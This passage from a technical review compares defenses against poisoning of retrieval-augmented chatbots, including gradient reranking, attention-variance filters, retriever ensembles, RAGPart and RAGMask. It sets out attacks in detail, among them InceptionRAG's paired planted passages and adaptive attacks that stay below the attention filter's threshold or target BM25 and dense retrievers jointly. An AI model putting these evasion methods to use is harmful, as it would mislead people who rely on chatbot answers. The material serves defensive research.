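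Rep is 1 if all the gradients are equal and falls toward 0 as they point in different directions. The penalty for disagreement is P₁ = −log Rep. A second penalty, P₂, depends on how far the gradients in the worst runs lie from the average. It rises steeply with that distance but can't exceed 6. The table applies both formulas to invented examples with two runs and gradients of two numbers.

| Gradients in the two runs | Rep | P₁ | P₂ |
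|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.35 | 5.84 |

The final score is s − w · (P₁ + P₂), where s is the original cosine. The weight w is meant to concentrate the penalties on high-scoring candidates, since only those can reach the top results. It is computed as

w = 1 / (1 + e^(μ − s)),

where μ is a score near the top of the list (with 55 candidates, the eighth highest). Taken as written, this weight does little. Cosines usually differ by only a few tenths, so w stays close to 0.5 for every candidate. Even the slight disagreement in the second row of the table would then cost a passage about 0.5 points, which is often more than the difference between a good match and a poor one. Stability may therefore decide much of the final order.

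Yin and colleagues tested ProGRank with 100 queries from each of three collections. Each query had 50 clean passages plus the poisoned ones, and a chatbot answered from the top five. The table gives the share of answers that a language model judged to be the attacker's, averaged over three attacks. It also includes GRADA, another reranking defense. The measure of clean answers differs between collections, so the clean-answer numbers are comparable only within a row.

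| Collection | Attack success, no defense | With GRADA | With ProGRank | Clean answers, no defense | With GRADA | With ProGRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 91.2% | 8.1% | 0% | 0.440 | 0.251 | 0.304 |
| Natural Questions | 75.6% | 5.5% | 0% | 0.175 | 0.150 | 0.225 |
| MS MARCO | 89.1% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.235 | 0.251 | 0.202 |

ProGRank blocked every attack by this measure, but answer quality on HotpotQA fell by almost a third. HotpotQA questions require several facts, so losing a useful passage from the top five probably harms a chatbot's answers more. The improvement on Natural Questions is well within the reported variation.

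Answering a query took 4.73 seconds with ProGRank and 0.90 seconds with GRADA. ProGRank's running time grows with the number of candidates because it computes gradients 20 times for each passage. That makes 1,100 gradient computations per query for 55 passages and would make 20,000 for 1,000, so a search engine could check only the top of the list in a reasonable time.

Yin and colleagues also report evasive attacks based on ProGRank's own score. The judge counted at most 3.4% of them as successful in every combination of attack and collection. That would be a strong result, but they don't describe how they built these attacks. An attacker would have to optimize a score that contains gradients and random changes, so the low rates may only reflect a weak search. Some of the paper's averages also don't match the rows they summarize.

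Harmless documents can also produce unusual gradients. *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (2025) uses a related signal, the size of the gradient under random masking, to find documents unlike those a retriever was trained on and so determine when it needs retraining. A document about a new product or an unfamiliar disease could therefore trigger a gradient-based detector even when there is no attack.

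### Attention in the model that writes the answer

The best-tested attention filter runs after ranking, to protect the chatbot that reads the retrieved passages. Its tests measure the chatbot's false answers, so they provide little evidence about how well the filter protects the search results themselves. An irrelevant advertisement that the chatbot ignores would receive little of its attention, so the filter could miss it and leave it ranked high.

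Attention weights are numbers that set how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) argue that if one poisoned passage among ten determines the answer, it should receive an unusual share of the attention. They claim only that existing attacks tend to produce this pattern, not that attention measures influence exactly.

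Their filter first averages the attention weights over all parts of the model. For each passage, it adds up the attention from the answer's tokens to the passage's most attended tokens (the top five, the top ten, or all of them). It then converts each sum into a percentage of the total and computes the variance of these percentages. If the variance exceeds 26.2, the filter removes the passage with the highest percentage and checks again. It stops when the variance is low enough or when it has removed as many passages as the defender assumes the attacker could have planted.

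With ten passages, the average share is 10%. If one passage has 28% and the other nine have 8% each, the variance is (18² + 9 · 2²) / 10 = 36, and the filter removes the passage with 28%. If the highest share is 22% and the other nine are equal, the variance is only 16, and the filter keeps the passage. A single passage can have a share of up to about 25% before the filter removes it.

Choudhary and colleagues set the limit at one standard deviation above the mean variance of clean results. If the variances followed a bell curve, about 16% of clean lists would exceed it. They accepted such false alarms because losing one good passage rarely changes the answer when others support it. The method assumes this redundancy and an attacker who controls only a minority of the passages.

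In the tests, one of the ten passages was poisoned. The filter worked best with Llama 2 on questions about recent news. Without the filter, instructions hidden in the poisoned passage produced the attacker's answer in 88.2% of cases. With it, the rate fell to between 1.6% and 5.0%, depending on how many tokens the filter counted. The filter was less reliable with a DeepSeek model, where it lowered the same attack's success rate from 49.6% to between 10.3% and 25.6%. It also reduced accuracy without an attack by an average of four to six percentage points. When the system used GPT-4o, whose weights are not public, the filter read the attention of a smaller open model instead and still worked.

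Choudhary and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks. They added the variance of the attention to the usual loss for producing the false answer, so the search looked for text that misled the model without drawing too much of its attention. The attacks succeeded up to 35% of the time. Each query took up to 10,000 seconds (almost three hours), so the researchers tested only 20 queries per dataset. The attacker also had to know the model's weights and the exact legitimate passages. The researchers concluded that such attacks were impractical on a large scale.

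### Spreading the signal over several passages

Because variance reacts most strongly to a single outlier, an attacker can also evade the filter by planting more than one passage. In the example with ten passages, one passage can hold about 25% of the attention without being detected. Two planted passages can hold about 20% each, or 40% together, if the other eight share the rest equally.

The InceptionRAG attack plants two passages, neither of which states the false answer to the user's question. One connects the false answer to a different subject, and the other equates that subject with the one in the question, so the chatbot reaches the false answer only by combining them. PoisonedRAG, an older attack, puts the false answer directly into each planted passage. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their attack on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with ten retrieved passages,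 two of them planted. The table shows how often the chatbot gave the attacker's answer.

| Collection | InceptionRAG, no defense | InceptionRAG, attention filter | PoisonedRAG, no defense | PoisonedRAG, attention filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 88.0% | 72.3% | 32.3% | 16.7% |
| HotpotQA | 90.3% | 75.3% | 76.2% | 49.0% |
| MS MARCO | 83.3% | 60.0% | 51.3% | 36.7% |

The attention filter reduces InceptionRAG's success, but the attacker still gets the desired answer in most cases. Zhang and colleagues report that 90.4% of successful attacks on Natural Questions survive the filter, while the two rates in the table imply 82%.

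InceptionRAG also weakens the argument that evading the filter takes too many resources. The attack needs only the chatbot's answers, not its weights. An initial search for persuasive wording took 38 to 234 minutes, depending on the chatbot and the collection, and the attacker could reuse the result for many questions. When no filter was in place, a successful attack then took an average of 1.6 to 4.1 requests to the chatbot. If a filter blocks the attack, the attacker tries other wordings, up to a limit of 25 requests per question.

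The comparison with the earlier adaptive attack isn't exact, since that attacker had one passage in ten and InceptionRAG has two. Gemini's attention weights aren't public, so the filter presumably used another model's. But PoisonedRAG also had two passages in this test, and the filter stopped a larger share of its attacks on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so the indirect wording seems to matter as well as the number of passages.

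Ranking did little to stop the attack, since each of three dense retrievers placed both planted passages in its top ten at least 95% of the time. Better chatbots didn't help either, because they are better at combining facts. Without a defense, the attack succeeded on Natural Questions 46.0% of the time with the small Llama 2 model and 88.0% with Gemini. Zhang and colleagues propose a majority vote over separate answers, like the one Qian tested, so that the chatbot never receives the two planted passages together.

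## Ensembles of rankers and of document fragments

An ensemble combines several rankings of the same documents, so unlike a detector, it doesn't have to decide whether a document is adversarial. If a document fools one model but not the others, their low scores pull it down in the combined list. A retriever can also score the parts of a document separately, so that a trigger in one part has less effect. Both methods rely on the attack failing on the other models or in the other parts of the text.

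### Combining scores or positions

The simplest ensemble averages scores. Models use different scales, so the system first maps each model's scores for a query onto the range from 0 to 1, with the lowest candidate at 0 and the highest at 1. With ŝᵢ for the scaled score from model i and wᵢ for that model's weight, the combined score is

S(q, d) = w₁ · ŝ₁(q, d) + w₂ · ŝ₂(q, d) + …

This scaling can help an attacker. Suppose a dense retriever scores a planted passage at 4, the right answer at 1.6 and the worst candidate at 0, so the scaled scores are 1, 0.4 and 0. BM25 gives the planted passage 0 and the answer 0.5, because the answer shares only some of the query's words. With equal weights, the planted passage ranks above the answer by 0.5 to 0.45. If the dense retriever had scored the planted passage at only 1.7, the answer would have ranked higher by 0.72 to 0.5. An extreme score pushes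 the other documents' scaled scores closer together, so the dense retriever does less to raise good documents above the rest.

Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF), which Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher proposed in 2009, uses positions instead of scores:

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rᵢ(d)),

where rᵢ(d) is the document's position in ranker i's list and k is a constant, usually 60. An extreme score gains nothing beyond first place. In this invented example, the luggage shop has fooled one of three rankers.

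| Document | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 | Ranker 3 (fooled) | RRF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport validity | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.0489 |
| Renewal advice | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.0481 |
| History of the passport | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.0474 |
| Page about visas | 60 | 60 | 61 | 0.0249 |
| Luggage advertisement | 400 | 400 | 1 | 0.0207 |

If the rankers agree on all the other documents, the advertisement ends up 85th. Fooling a second ranker would lift it to 26th. If the constant k were 1, a single first place would be enough to put it fifth overall. Real rankers disagree about ordinary documents, which lowers those documents' combined scores and lets the advertisement rank higher than in the example.

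### Better results and a larger index

Many search systems already combine BM25 with a dense retriever, because this gives better results even without an attack. *A Study on the Efficiency and Generalization of Light Hybrid Retrievers* (2022) compares several combinations, including BM25 with LITE, a dense retriever with very short vectors. The table shows how often the top 20 passages contained an answer. The dense retrievers were trained on Natural Questions but not on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about named people, places and things.

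| Retriever | Index size | Natural Questions | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 2.4 GB | 63.9% | 71.2% |
| DPR | 61.5 GB | 79.5% | 56.6% |
| BM25 and DPR | 63.9 GB | 82.6% | 73.3% |
| LITE | 2.5 GB | 75.1% | 35.0% |
| BM25 and LITE | 4.9 GB | 79.9% | 71.5% |

Adding BM25 to DPR improves results and makes the index only 4% larger. A second dense retriever of DPR's size would double the index, and every query would have to go through another neural network. Combining rerankers takes even more computation, since three of the same size triple the work for each candidate. A hybrid of BM25 and a dense retriever is therefore the ensemble that takes the fewest resources to run, but its value as a defense depends on whether attacks on the dense retriever also work on BM25.

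### Gibberish rarely transfers

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reports the broadest test of transfer between dense retrievers, covering eight models, six of them built on large language models. For each model, the researchers used HotFlip to produce 50 adversarial passages of 50 tokens each, optimized on training queries. The table shows how often at least one of these passages reached the top 20 for new queries when the attacker had full access to the model.

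| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(Contriever and BGE-M3 are the two older, BERT-style models.)

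The researchers then planted the passages made against each model in the collections searched by the other seven. The success rate was below 1% for every combination of models and collections. Passages made against GTE didn't work on GTE either, so their failure on other models is weak evidence. But passages that succeeded against Contriever for almost every HotpotQA question also failed on all the other models. An ensemble of these retrievers would probably have stopped all of these attacks, as long as the attacker optimized against only one member.

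The low rates with full access may be partly due to a weak attack. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) ran HotFlip against another retriever, Multilingual E5. The attack succeeded in 16% of cases after 30 rounds of search and in 90% after 100. GTE's perfect record might not hold against a better attack either. Adversarial Decoding had some success against GTE-Qwen, a retriever from the same family, although it targeted queries about chosen brands, which is easier than targeting every query in a collection.

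Operators choosing members for an ensemble might prefer larger models. In the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 11.0% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Models with more crowded embedding spaces were easier to poison on MS MARCO (correlation 0.91, excluding Contriever). The researchers also trained a small Qwen3 model to spread out its vectors, which cut the average cosine similarity on FiQA from 0.801 to 0.139 without harming search on that dataset. The retrained model was not consistently more stable when queries changed, and the researchers did not report testing it against poisoning.

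The study used no surrogate models, so it doesn't rule out attacks by someone who first imitates the target. Zhang and colleagues also found that their readable documents transferred poorly. They suggest that a defense could be based on this weakness, but expect that better generation methods might get around it.

### Readable text can fool several models

Pathmanathan and colleagues may already have such a method. Their attack, AdvRAGgen, trains a language model to rewrite an irrelevant document so that a retriever finds it for a particular query. The training rewards rewrites that are close to the query in Contriever's embedding space and to the original document's meaning, and penalizes copying the query's wording. Given the same rewritten documents, three other retrievers returned at least one of them for 70% to 95% of queries on Natural Questions and FiQA, compared with 91% and 94% for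 Contriever itself.

HotFlip probably differs because its strings of odd tokens exploit peculiarities of one model, while a rewrite that adds the query's subject to a document makes it a better match under any good retriever. Pasting in the query works for the same reason, and in these tests it succeeded 45% to 85% of the time across the four retrievers. An ensemble that stops HotFlip may therefore do little against text that is close to the query in meaning.

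BM25 differs more from a neural model than two neural models differ from each other, but in the PIAT experiment, 56.4% of the documents that PRADA had edited to fool BERT also rose under BM25. That figure counts documents that rose by even one place, so it doesn't show that more than half would have fooled a combination of the two. Across the whole list, positions shifted less than half as much under BM25 as under BERT. The figure also doesn't show whether the documents that climbed furthest under BERT were the ones that rose under BM25, which would determine their place in a combined list.

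PRADA also lowered BM25's MRR@10, from 0.1874 to 0.1624. This loss of 0.025 is well below BERT's 0.061, but the relative losses are close (13% and 16%). Some of PRADA's synonyms may be query words, which directly raise a document's BM25 score. Giving BM25 an equal vote in the final ranking could do more harm than the attack, because BERT under attack still scored 0.3225, far above BM25 on clean lists.

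### RAGPart: averaging fragments

RAGPart, one of two defenses by Pathmanathan and colleagues, uses a single retriever but splits each document. It relies on the fact that a fragment of an ordinary document usually has a vector similar to that of the whole. The main version works as follows:

1. Split each document into five fragments and compute a vector for each.
2. Form every combination of three fragments, which gives ten, and average the three vectors in each.
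3. Search ten versions of the collection, each using one of these combinations for every document.
4. Return the documents that appear most often in the ten result lists.

Suppose the luggage advertisement has a trigger in one fragment, which gives that fragment a score of 0.9 while the other four score 0.1. Six of the ten three-fragment combinations include the trigger, and each has an average score of (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.37. A useful page whose fragments all score 0.6 ranks above the advertisement in every list.

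The order of the steps matters because the trigger can still dominate the result if the system joins the text of three fragments before computing one vector. On FiQA with Contriever, that simpler method reduced HotFlip's success rate only from 95% to 76%, while RAGPart reduced it to 1% or less.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also calculate how many fragments an attacker can poison before the defense fails. They assume that a combination becomes adversarial only if it contains at least two poisoned fragments, and that the defense holds if fewer than half of the combinations are adversarial. If two of five fragments are poisoned, three of the ten combinations contain both, so the defense holds. If three are poisoned, seven combinations contain at least two, so it fails. The first assumption favors the defender, because one fragment with a very long vector could dominate an average.

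### RAGMask: removing influential words

RAGMask changes documents only after a first search, which returns more candidates than the system needs. It masks a short stretch of each candidate, ten tokens in the main attack tests, and recomputes the document's similarity to the query. If the similarity falls by at least a set threshold δ, RAGMask removes the stretch. After checking every stretch, it scores what remains of each document and ranks the candidates again.

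With δ = 0.01, RAGMask would remove a trigger whose masking lowers the similarity from 0.80 to 0.45, but keep a stretch of text whose masking lowers it only to 0.795. The words that answer the query also raise the similarity, so RAGMask can just as easily remove "valid for ten years" from a good page about passports.

### What the two defenses cost

The tests used 512 queries and four retrievers on Natural Questions and FiQA. For each query, the attacker tried to promote three irrelevant documents. The table shows the results on Natural Questions. Clean success is the share of queries for which the system retrieved at least one relevant document when there was no attack, and attack success is the share for which it retrieved at least one AdvRAGgen document.

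| Retriever | Clean success, no defense | RAGPart | RAGMask | Attack success, no defense | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% | 91% | 6% | 8% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% | 79% | 3% | 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% | 70% | 5% | 7% |

RAGPart and RAGMask held attack success to 14% or less on both collections and against all four attacks (two versions of HotFlip, query insertion and AdvRAGgen). In ordinary search without attacks, RAGPart lowers the success rate by 16 to 37 percentage points and RAGMask by 9 to 20, a loss that Pathmanathan and colleagues describe as minimal. When RAGPart is used with ANCE, two thirds of the queries that previously retrieved a relevant document no longer do. Few operators would accept this loss unless attacks were very common.

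Splitting FiQA's documents into 20 fragments instead of five lowered RAGPart's clean success from 60% to 26%, probably because very short fragments contain too little information. Requiring a document to appear in all ten result lists, instead of counting votes, lowered it from 36% to 19% with Contriever.

RAGMask can be adjusted more. In a separate test on FiQA without a defense, clean success was 74% and AdvRAGgen's attack success was 95%. Masking 25 tokens at a time with δ = 0.05 lowered clean success to 71% and attack success to 9%, a much better tradeoff than in the table. However, attack success fell to 57% even with δ = 0.5, a limit so loose that RAGMask should remove almost nothing. Part of the measured protection may therefore come from something other than masking.

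The researchers compared their defenses with two simpler ones, paraphrasing and perplexity filtering. Paraphrasing each document with Llama 3.3 70B before the search broke HotFlip's triggers but did not stop query insertion or AdvRAGgen. Perplexity filtering had the same weakness, since GPT-2 gave AdvRAGgen's documents an average perplexity of 74 on Natural Questions, lower than the 143 it gave unaltered documents. The results only partly support the researchers' view that perplexity is effective against gradient attacks. HotFlip documents averaged 5,726 when made against ANCE but only 113 when made against Multilingual E5, so a filter would miss many of the latter.

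RAGPart does most of its computation before the search. Computing vectors for five fragments takes about as long as for one whole document, but each search compares the query with ten vectors per document instead of one. RAGMask doesn't need a larger index, but it runs the retriever again for every masked stretch. With 50 candidates of 300 tokens each and ten-token masks, this adds 1,500 runs per query.

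### Attacking all the members at once

An attacker who knows the ensemble can optimize against all its members together, by looking for the text d′ that maximizes

w₁ · f₁(q, d′) + w₂ · f₂(q, d′) + …

Each candidate text then has to go through every model. Gradient methods also need the models to share the same tokens, but Adversarial Decoding doesn't, and adding a goal to it only requires another scoring function. Zhang and colleagues did not try it on several retrievers at once. Against BM25, an attacker who knows the query can include its words in the text. Covering many unknown queries is harder, as Zhong and colleagues showed when they tried to poison BM25 and failed.

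Hybrid retrieval looked very strong at first in *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026), which tested an attack that plants two documents that work together in a collection of 67,941 computer security posts. With a dense retriever alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks (38%). When BM25 contributed 30% to 70% of the score, none of the 50 attacks succeeded. Adding keywords to the documents afterward didn't help the attacker.

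Thornton then optimized the documents for vector similarity and word overlap together, and this joint attack succeeded in 20% to 44% of cases, depending on the weights. Success also required the documents to stay out of the results for harmless queries, so the failures aren't necessarily evidence that the hybrid offered protection. By the same measure, the original attack had succeeded only 6% of the time against the dense retriever alone. The two results aren't directly comparable because the joint attack was tested on an easier collection of 2,000 documents, with only 25 trials. But the joint attack's success shows that the drop to 0% depended on the attacker ignoring BM25.

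On a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, the hybrid gave no protection even against the original attack. Both planted documents reached the top five in all 25 trials, with or without BM25. Thornton counted these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for nearly all the harmless queries, but that would matter little to a spammer.

Qian's adaptive attack on the combination of BM25, a dense retriever and a reranker also took word overlap into account. It raised the share of questions with the planted document in the top ten from 67.3% to 71.6%, which reversed only about a quarter of the drop that the defense had caused in the static attack's success. The time per document rose from 15 to 51 minutes, and the text became slightly less fluent.

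Two tests are little evidence, and neither involved several dense retrievers. Pathmanathan and colleagues did not optimize an attack against RAGPart or RAGMask. They argue that defeating RAGPart's averaging would take unusually long vectors, which are hard to produce and easy to detect. GASLITE has produced such vectors on one version of Contriever, although a norm filter stopped most of those attacks. An attacker could also do without long vectors by making every fragment relevant to the query. Pathmanathan and colleagues concede that neither defense can stop a document like "The capital of France is Berlin", which matches the question as well as the true answer does.
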